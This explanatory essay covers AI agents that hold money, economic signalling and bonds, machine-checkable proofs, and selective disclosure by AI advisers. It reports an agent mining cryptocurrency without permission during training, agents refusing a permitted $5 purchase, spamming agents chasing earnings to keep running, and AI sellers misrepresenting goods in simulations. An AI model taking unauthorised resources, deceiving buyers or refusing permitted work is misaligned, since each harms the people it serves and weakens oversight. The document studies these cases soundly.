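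By October little had changed. RentAHuman's founder said that people usually post the tasks, and none of four workers interviewed by the Spanish newspaper El País had ever worked for an AI, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026). So an agent can hire a person if someone gives it the money, but agents rarely seem to do this without a human behind the request.

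### What agents have done with money

Agents that can spend money are also good targets for other people's persuasion. In February 2026 a stranger on X asked for money from Lobstar Wilde, an agent that traded cryptocurrency from a wallet its developer had funded. The agent meant to send a small amount but sent tokens nominally worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The developer could still have taken away the wallet, but could not undo the transfer.

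Anthropic had seen a milder version of this in 2025, when Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, while people did the physical work. Customers talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and the shop lost money. Newer models did better in a later phase.

Other agents would not spend money at all. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, written for the humorous computer science conference SIGBOVIK, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues offered eleven agents a prepaid card with $5 of real money on it and told them to buy whatever they liked. Seven refused. One advised the researchers to freeze the card because they had exposed its number, and another decided that they were running a scam. A third, which had access to the draft of the paper, guessed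 that it was part of an experiment. An eighth agent started the task but never finished.

The other three gave the $5 to charity, though not entirely by themselves. One chose the Wikimedia Foundation and asked the researchers to make the payment. Another filled in a donation form for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and asked permission before submitting it. It had access to stored information about a security researcher, and explained that the charity suited "your field". An agent of the same type without that information chose Médecins Sans Frontières.

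Cesarano and colleagues contrast the refusals with Project Vend, where Claude bought inventory for weeks. They conclude that the power to spend comes from how a company deploys a model rather than from the model itself. The two cases involved different versions of Claude and very different instructions, so the comparison can't settle this, but products like Dots also suggest it. They buy things because OpenAI built them to and their users connected an account.

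By contrast, the agents of iLands, a platform where people set up AI agents to find paid work, were willing to trade but had hardly any money. In September 2026 they flooded journalists, lawyers and academics with emails offering services such as fact-checking an article for $20. Koebler (2026) explains in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that the agents' earnings could pay for the computing they needed to keep running. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who writes about AI consciousness, received about 40 of these emails in a week. The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised and said that neither the platform nor a human had directed the agents to send them.

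Ernie Smith, a freelance journalist, got more than a dozen emails from AI agents in three days, most of them offering research for around $25 (Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026)). The offers insulted Smith, who did this work for a living. An agent called Yun told another outlet that it had received no orders in 26 days and that looking for work was "a survival mechanic". *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Yun's profile picture appeared to show a child. Yun had nothing to offer that would back up its plea.

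### How far could an agent get without permission?

An agent today can send email, pay for data, rent a server and advertise for workers if a human gives it an account and some money. Without them it controls much less. At least one agent has taken resources for itself, by mining cryptocurrency without permission during its training. Keeping a resource is harder than taking it, because the people who own the machines can usually find out and intervene.

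Copied information is the easiest thing for an agent to keep, since the original owner can't delete a copy that is out of reach. A cryptocurrency wallet is the next easiest. If the agent has the only key, no bank can freeze the account, although the company that issues the stablecoin USDC can block particular addresses. The agent still needs a computer to use the information or the wallet. A developer can't recall copies of a model it has released for anyone to download, but whoever owns the machine running a copy can shut that copy down.

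An agent without a sponsor would therefore have to earn enough each month to pay for its own computing, and find companies willing to rent it machines. Yun's 26 days without an order suggest that earning that much was difficult in 2026, at least for an agent selling articles to people who could get a chatbot to write them for free. A more capable agent with something better to sell might earn enough.

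## When does paying a cost make an AI's message believable?

An AI agent with a budget can spend money to make its words more credible, as well as to pay people for what they do, but spending a lot is not enough. If a bank's AI adviser spent £50 on computing to answer a customer's question, she would learn only that somebody thought the answer was worth £50, and a bank that wanted to mislead her could have spent the same.

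In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) examined how employers can tell stronger applicants from weaker ones before hiring them. A costly act separates the two groups only if it costs the stronger applicants less. In his example, weaker applicants are worth 1 to an employer and stronger ones are worth 2. A unit of education costs weaker applicants 1 and stronger ones 0.5, and it makes nobody more productive.

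Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the threshold raises an applicant's wage by 1. It would cost a weaker applicant 1.5 but costs a stronger one only 0.75, so only stronger applicants do it. The employer's belief that educated applicants are better is therefore correct, even though they learned nothing from their education. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives this result. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would face the same choice, and the employer could learn nothing from who was educated. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the stronger applicants more but gives the employer no new information.

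### How a bond separates honest senders from liars

With a bond, everyone puts up the same sum but liars expect to lose more of it. Suppose being believed is worth £100 to a sender, who must first deposit a sum B with a third party. A judge later checks the claim, and the sender forfeits the deposit if the judge finds it false. Honest senders lose it 5% of the time, because they and the judge both make mistakes, while dishonest ones lose it 90% of the time. An honest sender will post the bond if

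0.05 × B < £100, or B < £2,000,

and a dishonest one will stay away if

0.9 × B > £100, or B > £111 (roughly).

A £500 bond costs an honest sender £25 on average and a dishonest one £450, so only the honest sender profits from posting it. A listener who sees the bond can infer that the sender believes its claim. The claim may still be wrong, since an AI that is honestly mistaken would post the bond too.

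The range is wide because liars are 18 times as likely as honest senders to lose their bond. A bond can still fail if the sender is rich and cares less about losing money. A rich company that cares about every pound still won't give up £450 to gain £100. But if a pound matters only a tenth as much to a rich liar as to an ordinary honest sender, deterring that liar takes a bond of more than £1,111. If a pound matters only a twentieth as much, it takes more than £2,222, which the honest sender would refuse to post.

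A larger prize causes similar trouble. If being believed is worth £1,000 to everybody, a £500 bond fails, but one between £1,111 and £20,000 works. If only the liar's prize grows, and by more than 18-fold, no bond works. This could easily happen, because a fraudster after someone's life savings has much more to gain from being believed than an honest adviser who earns a small fee.

Bonds also need a competent judge. If honest senders lost their deposits 40% of the time and liars 50%, the workable range would shrink to between £200 and £250. If the judge penalised honest senders more often than liars, say 30% of the time against 20%, a bond would be worse than no bond, because only liars would post a £400 bond. A bond would not work for a claim that no judge could rule on, such as that a fund "feels right for someone like you".

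*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) reports a test of bonds in an online game in which 250 Americans bought goods from software sellers. Half saw only sellers' ratings. For the other half, sellers could also put a deposit behind the claim that a product was of high quality, and a cheated buyer could pay a small fee to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. Products with deposits sold better and found their first buyer sooner. The referee judging these challenges was infallible, which makes the scheme look more effective than it would be with a fallible one. Per sale, an honest seller with a deposit earned 6, a cheat with a deposit earned 2, and a cheat without one earned 8, so the deposits could deter cheating only if buyers avoided goods that lacked them.

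### Sunk costs, bets and binding commitments

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes four kinds of costly signals that governments and companies can use to show their intentions on AI. They can bind themselves with public commitments, sink money into test facilities, commit to future costs such as ongoing checks on their systems, or pay up front for something that may earn back its cost over time. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about these costs differently from governments.

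For a single message from an AI, the main options look like this:

| Form of backing | When the sender pays | What deters a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost, such as an advertisement | In advance, true or false | Earning less from it than an honest sender |
| Bond | If a judge finds the claim false | The risk of forfeiting the deposit |
| Bet | If the claim fails (the sender wins if it holds) | Expecting to lose |
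| Binding commitment | When it would rather do something else | Losing the freedom to go back on its word |

A sunk cost is the same for honest and dishonest senders, so paying it makes a message believable only if honest senders gain enough to cover the cost and dishonest senders don't. Suppose an advertisement costs £80. If an honest seller's customers keep coming back and bring in £200, while a cheat's customers bring in £60 before they realise they've been cheated, only the honest seller will pay for the advertisement. But a scammer who can take £100 from each victim at the first meeting would pay for it too.

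A bet rewards an honest sender and punishes a liar. Suppose the bet is at even odds, and the chances of losing are again 5% for the honest sender and 90% for the liar. The liar expects to lose 80p for every pound staked, so a stake above £125 deters a liar who would gain £100 from being believed. The honest sender expects to win 90p per pound and would happily stake more. But it is hard to find someone to take the other side, because anyone who thinks the sender is honest should refuse.

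Binding commitments are better at backing promises than factual claims. If the wholesaler's sales agent tells the shopkeeper that the wholesaler won't supply the shop next door, the wholesaler can sign a contract that says so. Signing costs the wholesaler little if it intends to keep the promise and much more if it doesn't.

### Who loses the money when an AI posts a bond?

The calculations so far assume that whoever decides what to say also bears the loss, but with an AI these can be different parties. If the bank approves its adviser's £500 bond, the bank stands to lose the money, so the bond is evidence about what the bank believes. The model has no money to lose, and the developer that trained it loses nothing directly, though it might lose customers if there is a scandal.

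An agent that spends a delegated budget on an aim its owner doesn't share is like an employee gambling with the firm's cash. When it puts down a deposit, it gives up only the other uses it had for the money. The owner might cut its budget or shut it down afterwards, but that would deter the agent only if its aim depended on that particular copy still running. If other copies pursue the same aim, losing one matters much less.

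Potential losses can still influence an AI that owns nothing. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) cites a series of studies in which AI agents behaved worse when honesty conflicted with their payoff. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the sellers and buyers. The sellers misrepresented their goods when only ratings restrained them, but did so less when they could stake deposits on their claims. The money was imaginary and the sellers' budgets reset every round, so losing a deposit did not reduce what a seller could spend later. It was enough that the loss reduced the profit the agents were supposed to maximise, so deposits might not influence an agent with a different aim.

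An AI can gain more from a lie by telling it to many people at once. If it shows one bonded claim to 1,000 people, and each person who believes it is worth £100 to the AI, the AI stands to gain up to £100,000. A £500 bond would deter a liar in a single conversation, but deterring this one would take a single bond of more than £111,000 or a separate bond for each listener.

Penalties on an account are also weak, because the operator can open another one. In the truth-warrants game, sellers could drop a bad rating for free by changing their brand name. They couldn't avoid losing a deposit that way, because they had already handed over the money and it was tied to the claim.

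Honest senders may have no money to stake. Van Alstyne (2020), in *Proposal*, suggested that a politician with little money could have a fact-checker approve a political ad in advance, and investors would then underwrite the pledge. An AI agent could do the same, and its listeners would be relying on the underwriter's checks. But if the money comes from an ally who wants the claim believed whether or not it is true, it shows only how much the ally will pay.

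### How AI makes old signals worthless

People have long judged one another by effort, particularly in writing. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) calls an observable action a "mental proof" if it certifies a hidden fact about someone's mind. An action can do this in two ways. It can be a signal in Spence's sense, which would not be worth the effort or expense to someone who lacked the quality in question. It can also be a proof of knowledge, an idea borrowed from cryptography, in which someone does something that would be very hard without knowing the relevant facts.

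A good apology takes thought, which suggests that the writer values the relationship, and its details show that the writer understands what went wrong. AI can supply both. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite experiments by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling and grammar did not have this effect. Similarly, a company's chatbot can produce 300 thoughtful words in a second, so its apology is no evidence that anyone at the company considered a customer's complaint. A £30 refund would be better evidence, at least if giving it is profitable only for a company that intends to treat the customer well enough to keep her.

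A signal can still work after AI lowers the cost of sending it. If AI halved both groups' costs in Spence's example, the employer could separate them again by requiring between 2 and 4 units of education. If AI made their costs equal, no requirement would separate them. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, reach a similar result in a model where workers can buy AI output and pass it off as their own. Employers can still tell workers apart, but the most able may have to work harder than before to stand out. Once AI is cheap and workers can also sell their output on the side, the signal no longer depends on effort.

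Honest senders can lose from this too. In an example from *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024), AI cuts a professor's cost of writing a strong recommendation letter from 4 to 1. Employers then consider such letters only one time in six, and the professor is worse off because nobody can credibly promise not to use the AI.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) provides the best evidence from a real market. It studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. Each applicant sent a price and a short letter. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely the letters fitted the job, and compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

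Before ChatGPT, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who sent tailored letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Yet the average applicant spent only a minute and a half reading the advert and writing the letter. By 2024 the value of the same relative improvement had fallen to $14.85, and tailoring no longer predicted how the job would turn out. Letters from the site's own AI tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT. Among the AI letters, those that took longer scored lower.

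Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This estimates what letters had been worth, with everything else held fixed. Real employers were still paying something for tailored letters in 2024, perhaps out of habit. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) likewise reports that people form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI use is widespread.

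### Can new signals replace the old ones?

Employers who stop trusting letters can look at other evidence, such as a worker's reputation score. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) followed more than five million applications on the same site during 2023, when the site gave some members the AI tool. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting an employer's reply fell by 52%, while the correlation between a worker's reputation score and getting one rose by 22%. The researchers found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion over the five months after the launch.

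This is reassuring about the market as a whole, and Galdin and Silbert also found that the share of jobs completed hardly moved. But they estimate that visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability. Employers may have switched to a signal that is harder to fake without recovering much of the information they used to get from the letters. Newcomers, who have no reputation yet, are the most likely to lose out.

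Human writing may keep some value where readers know who used AI. According to *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned about applicants' use of language models put more weight on high-quality letters written by people. In Empiricrafting's podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill says that AI flattens differences under some conditions and reveals skill more clearly under others. Spence's condition suggests that the outcome depends on whether AI helps the weak or the strong more.

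Another replacement is a test that AI cannot take for the applicant, such as a supervised work trial. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, calls this a hard signal and finds that it can restore employers' ability to tell strong applicants from weak ones. But in his model, raising the minimum level of testing can also leave employers knowing less, because the company that sells the AI may stop serving strong applicants and start helping weak ones imitate them.

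Tests and reputation systems also need somebody to run them. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give the example of a student in a country without a working system of qualifications. The student could once have won over a busy professor with a thoughtful email, but the professor can now infer little about the student from one.

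## Which claims can an AI prove to someone who does not trust it?

An AI with no reputation and no money to stake can still prove some things to a stranger. If it gives her a proof that a conjecture is false, she can check the proof regardless of who wrote it, whereas if it only says so, she has to ask how reliable the AI is, as she would with any testimony.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that a language model tends to fill gaps with plausible text and risks no reputation by being wrong, which is a reason to discount its testimony about mathematics. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude what mathematicians had believed about the Jacobian conjecture before the discovery of a counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one, although a mathematician at Anthropic had used Claude to find one a couple of days earlier.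 Claude's denial did not cast doubt on the counterexample, because anyone could check it without asking Claude.

Some claims are much easier to check than others:

| Claim | What the receiver can check | What she still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| "This number has these two factors" | The multiplication | Her own arithmetic |
| "This program breaks that code" | Whether it works on keys she chose | That it would work on other keys |
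| "This theorem is true" | A formal proof, using a checking program | The program, and her reading of the theorem |
| "This drug lowers blood pressure" | The calculations, or a new trial | That the data are real and nothing else explains them |
| "Sales will rise next year" | Nothing until next year | The forecaster |
| "I want what is best for you" | Past behaviour | That the behaviour will continue |

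### Formulas and working code

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that move each point of a space to another using polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the conjecture says, another polynomial map can always undo the first. In July 2026, after his friend Akhil Mathew asked about the problem, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a map that breaks this rule. It sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

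- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* explains that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that three different inputs give the same output. For example, (0, 0, −¼), (1, −1½, 6½) and (−1, 1½, 6½) all go to (−¼, 0, 0). No inverse map can exist, because it would have to send (−¼, 0, 0) back to three different points.

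A patient teenager could check those three points by hand. The determinant takes more algebra, but a short program can do it, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* prints one. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result separately with the proof checker Isabelle. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that it is extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. By contrast, two famous mathematicians, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, had each claimed to prove the conjecture, and others found subtle errors in their arguments, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. (The two-dimensional case is still open.)

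Factorisations are also hard to find and easy to check. Eric Lu announced in September 2026 that he had factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number. Gudipati (2026) gives the larger factor in full in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, so anyone with a computer can divide RSA-260 by it and confirm that there is no remainder.

Working code is nearly as convincing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's researchers found the attack with Claude Mythos Preview, and it runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green observes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that Anthropic could send people the code and let them see whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. The receiver should choose the keys and messages herself,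 because otherwise the sender could have prepared the answers. She should also run the code on an isolated machine, since a program from someone she distrusts may do more than the sender says.

Green adds that smaller improvements, such as the faster attack Anthropic found on a reduced form of the AES cipher, are harder to check. A faster attack may still be far too slow for anyone to run, in which case the receiver needs a proof that it would work.

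### Proofs that only a machine can read

Many proofs are too long for a sceptic to read. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer do most of the checking. The author writes out every step in code, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from a few axioms by fixed rules. Anthropic used Lean for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote out in August 2026, following Andrew Wiles's known argument. The proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

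The sceptic still has to trust the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a bogus few-line proof of the same theorem. The security company had found a bug that affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it in 4.34. One protection is to run the proof through several kernels that different people wrote, since they are less likely to share a bug.

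Claude's solution of the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic published on 2 December 2026, has had this treatment. The problem concerns operators, rules that move the points of an infinite-dimensional space in a regular way. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space (a space with well-behaved lengths and angles) must map some smaller part of the space, other than the zero point alone, into itself. Claude constructed one that doesn't. According to Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026), the construction starts with finite-dimensional spaces whose operators send every point to zero when applied enough times, joins them into larger and larger systems with small adjustments, and takes the limit.

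Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside check. The auditors rebuilt the proof on Lean 4.34.1, ran it through three kernels, and confirmed that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. They also checked that the theorem concerns a Hilbert space rather than the more general Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples. All three kernels would have accepted a proof about the wrong kind of space, even though it would not have been a new result.

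### Is the theorem the one people had in mind?

A proof checker confirms only the theorem as written, so somebody has to read the statement and its definitions. Suppose a bank's AI adviser sends a customer a formal proof that every customer who has held the bank's fund for 30 years made a profit. If the fund is only ten years old, no customer has held it that long, so the statement is true and any checker will accept the proof.

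It is easy to check that the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is the right one, because it fits on one line and Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a version. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a program compared the statement it proved with Mathlib's and found that they matched.

Quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, is much harder to state. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists, meaning that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. To state in Lean that the theory exists, someone has to choose the properties that any such theory must have. In March, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues had done this for a much simpler theory whose particles don't interact (*Formalization of QFT*, 2026).

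OpenAI gave its proof to a committee of five outside physicists, including Michael Douglas. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem, and declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Its members did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Readers therefore relied on Lean for the logic and on the committee for whether the code stated the right problem. They had to take the committee's word for part of this until it released the remaining material about a month after the announcement.

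Even then people disagreed about what OpenAI had proved. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* notes that the proof does not establish the "mass gap", the other half of the prize problem, or show that the theory is unique when extended to infinite space. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, denies in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the result solves half of the prize problem. He objects even more strongly to OpenAI describing a companion result as completing the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles, because that result contains no Higgs field, which gives many of those particles their mass. No proof checker can settle these objections, because they are about how OpenAI described its results.

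OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, raised two further difficulties. First, it shows that a smooth flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it, as TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains. The official problem allows such a force, but whether a flow can break down without one remains unanswered. Second, the checker approved only the Lean proof, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that this proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

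### How to prove knowledge of a secret

An AI that has worked out somebody's private key could prove this by publishing the key, but then anyone could use it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the receiver that the sender knows a secret without revealing anything else about it. In the simplest kind, called interactive, the receiver asks questions the sender can't predict.

Here is an example with tiny numbers, in which every result is a remainder after division by 23. The private key is a number x from 0 to 21, and the public key is the remainder of 5ˣ. Suppose the public key is 8 and the AI says it knows x. (It is 6, because 5⁶ is 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8. Anyone could find this by trying all 22 numbers, but real keys have far too many possibilities.) Each round goes like this:

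1. The AI picks a random number r from 0 to 21, say 15, and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19.
2. The receiver tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, the AI reveals r, and she checks that 5¹⁵ does leave 19.
4. If it lands tails, the AI reveals r + x, which is 21 (it would subtract 22 from a total of 22 or more). She checks that 5²¹ leaves the same remainder as 19 × 8. Both leave 14.

Anyone who could answer both questions could subtract 15 from 21 and get the key. An AI that doesn't know the key can therefore prepare for heads or for tails, but not for both, so it fails each round half the time. Its chance of passing every round is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after 20. An AI that knows the key always passes, so each pass has a likelihood ratio of 2, which doubles the odds that the AI knows the key. A receiver who started at 1,000 to 1 against the claim would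 be at about 1,000 to 1 in favour after 20 passes.

The person checking the proof learns nothing about the key, because she sees either a random number or the key with a random number added to it. She also can't use the record to convince a friend, who might suspect that she and the AI agreed on the coin tosses beforehand. To convince the public, senders replace the coin with a standard function that scrambles their own first message into unpredictable questions.

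### Google's proof about elliptic-curve keys

Google used a public proof of this kind in March 2026. Its researchers had designed circuits (programs for a quantum computer) that would help break the elliptic-curve keys protecting most cryptocurrencies. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) estimates that a future machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a key in a few minutes. The researchers kept the circuits secret to avoid helping attackers.

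The proof shows only that Google has a circuit of the stated size that correctly adds points on the curve, a step the attack relies on, for 9,024 pseudo-random inputs (Symbolic Software, 2026). A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would pass all those tests only about once in 8,000 attempts. The proof does not cover the estimates of half a million qubits and a few minutes, which depend on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built yet.

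Two weeks later, a researcher at Trail of Bits produced a forged proof that passed Google's verification. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains how. Google's program ran the hidden circuit and counted its Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations. The researcher labelled these operations with an invalid code, so the program carried them out without counting them. A second bug let the circuit erase qubits in a way that real quantum circuits can't. The forgery appeared to need no Toffoli gates and fewer qubits than either of Google's circuits. Google fixed the code, and the bugs did not affect its scientific claims. By June other people had rebuilt and improved the secret circuits, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026).

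An AI's operator could use the same technique to certify what a model computed. *These researchers are terrified of A.I* (Weiss, 2023) described a startup, Modulus Labs, that planned to hold AI models accountable in this way. A bank could prove, without publishing the model, that its advice to a customer came from a regulator-approved model using her real income and debts. But the proof would certify only that a given program turned certain inputs into a certain output, not the motive behind the advice. If the bank had trained the approved model to favour its own fund, the proof would be just as valid. A program that tested for bad motives would help only if it worked, which the proof can't establish.

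### The December 2026 cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

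The public therefore has only testimony. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that two days earlier Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had told reporters the discovery was new, "valid" and relevant to algorithms now in use. He gave no specifics. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had been briefed and couldn't yet share all the details.

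This testimony is good because the British agency employs expert cryptographers and has no AI models to sell, and the two companies are rivals. Both companies are also moving their own systems to the new standards years early, in the first half of 2027. Such a move is expensive, which suggests they believe what they say, but the evidence is weak because the move also protects them from quantum computers. Their agreement with the agency may mean little if they all depend on the same briefings, and outsiders can't tell whether the agency tested the attacks itself.

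Outsiders also can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. By contrast, when Anthropic published four papers on post-quantum cryptography, independent experts could read them. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that they concluded even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needed. No realistic computer could perform that many, so the public learned that the research was an advance but harmless in practice.

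If the December attacks can recover real keys, the companies could let outsiders supply test keys and prove that they had broken them, as in the coin-toss example, though this might reveal which algorithm is weak. If the attacks are still too slow to run, this test would not work, and the companies would need something more like Google's proof. Babbush and Neven had urged other teams to use such proofs, partly because an unsupported claim about broken cryptography can do damage by itself. The companies' advice does not depend on their claim, since the British agency was already telling organisations to move their most important systems by 2031.

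### Causes, forecasts and intentions

Most of what people want to know from an AI is not mathematics. If an AI says that a drug lowers blood pressure, it can prove that it did the calculations correctly, but not that the patients existed or that nothing else explains the improvement. The receiver can run her own trial, but that may take years.

Nobody can check whether a forecast is right until the date it covers. But an AI can prove afterwards that it made the forecast in advance, for instance by publishing a scrambled version that it can unscramble later but can't change.

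Intentions are harder still to prove because they may never become clear. A patient liar can behave exactly like an honest adviser until lying is to its advantage. A binding commitment could restrain such a liar without proving what the liar wants.

### Does a proof make the sender's advice more believable?

Suppose the bank's adviser settles a famous conjecture and then tells the customer to put her savings in the bank's fund. She should believe the theorem, but an honest AI and a dishonest one of equal skill could both have proved it. As evidence of honesty the proof has a likelihood ratio of 1, so her opinion of the adviser's motives should stay where it was. (The adviser can also choose which truths to prove.)

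A proof is evidence only of the ability that produced it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result took about 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours, so it is weak evidence of what one chatbot can do in a minute. Skill in mathematics also may not carry over to personal finance. If an AI adviser's aims differ from those of the person it advises, greater skill is a reason for more caution.

An investor could ask an AI to prove the parts of its advice that are arithmetic. For example, a fee of 0.4% a year takes about 7.7% of a holding over 20 years, and she can check that with a calculator. The AI can't prove that the fund will earn enough to justify the fee, because that is a forecast.

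## Can checkable evidence still mislead a careful listener?

An AI that can prove its claims can still choose which ones to prove. If a bank's AI adviser shows a customer five accurate charts and leaves out a sixth, she can check all five and still get the wrong idea. The bank may make that choice instead, by deciding which files the adviser can open, so even an honest adviser can pass on a misleading selection. How much the selection misleads the customer depends partly on what she infers from a missing chart.

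### Why silence can give everything away

Grossman's and Milgrom's 1981 papers on verifiable information showed that, under some conditions, a sender can't hide bad news by keeping quiet. Suppose an AI agent sells used cars for a dealer. A third of the cars are worth £9,000, a third £6,000 and a third £3,000. Buyers can't tell them apart and pay whatever they expect a car to be worth. The dealer has an inspection report on every car, which the agent can show or withhold but can't alter.

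If the agent never showed a report, every car would sell for the average, £6,000. But that can't last:

1. The agent gains £3,000 by showing the report on a £9,000 car.
2. Buyers then realise that a car without a report is not one of the best, and offer £4,500, the average of the other two kinds.
3. At that price, the agent gains by showing the report on a £6,000 car too.
4. Only the £3,000 cars are left without reports, so buyers offer £3,000 for them.

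Economists call this unravelling. The agent has volunteered nothing bad, yet buyers know what every car is worth.

Unravelling depends on the evidence being free to show. If showing a report cost £2,000, unravelling could stop after the best cars, because the agent would net only £4,000 by showing the report for a £6,000 car and could get £4,500 by staying silent.

Buyers also have to know that the evidence exists. Suppose half of the good cars and half of the bad ones had never been inspected. Three-quarters of the cars without a visible report would then be uninspected, and buyers would pay £5,250 for a car without one. The dealer would gain £2,250 by hiding a bad report.

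The evidence must also be complete. If the agent has separate reports on the engine and the brakes, but the buyer doesn't know the brakes were tested, showing only a good engine report looks like full disclosure.

Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that a yes-or-no decision can also prevent unravelling. If every car were priced at a fixed £5,000, buyers who saw no reports would buy any car, since the average car is worth £6,000. The agent would have no reason to show the good reports, and the cars worth £3,000 would sell along with the rest.

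Finally, buyers have to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a game in which a sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver or stay silent. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Someone who buys a car every few years gets little feedback, while a company whose AI talks to thousands of buyers can measure how they react to a missing report.

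### The prosecutor and the judge

A sender who designs the evidence can profit even from a listener who makes every inference correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, use the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks a wrongful conviction is as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. (At exactly 50% she could go either way, and the model assumes she convicts.)

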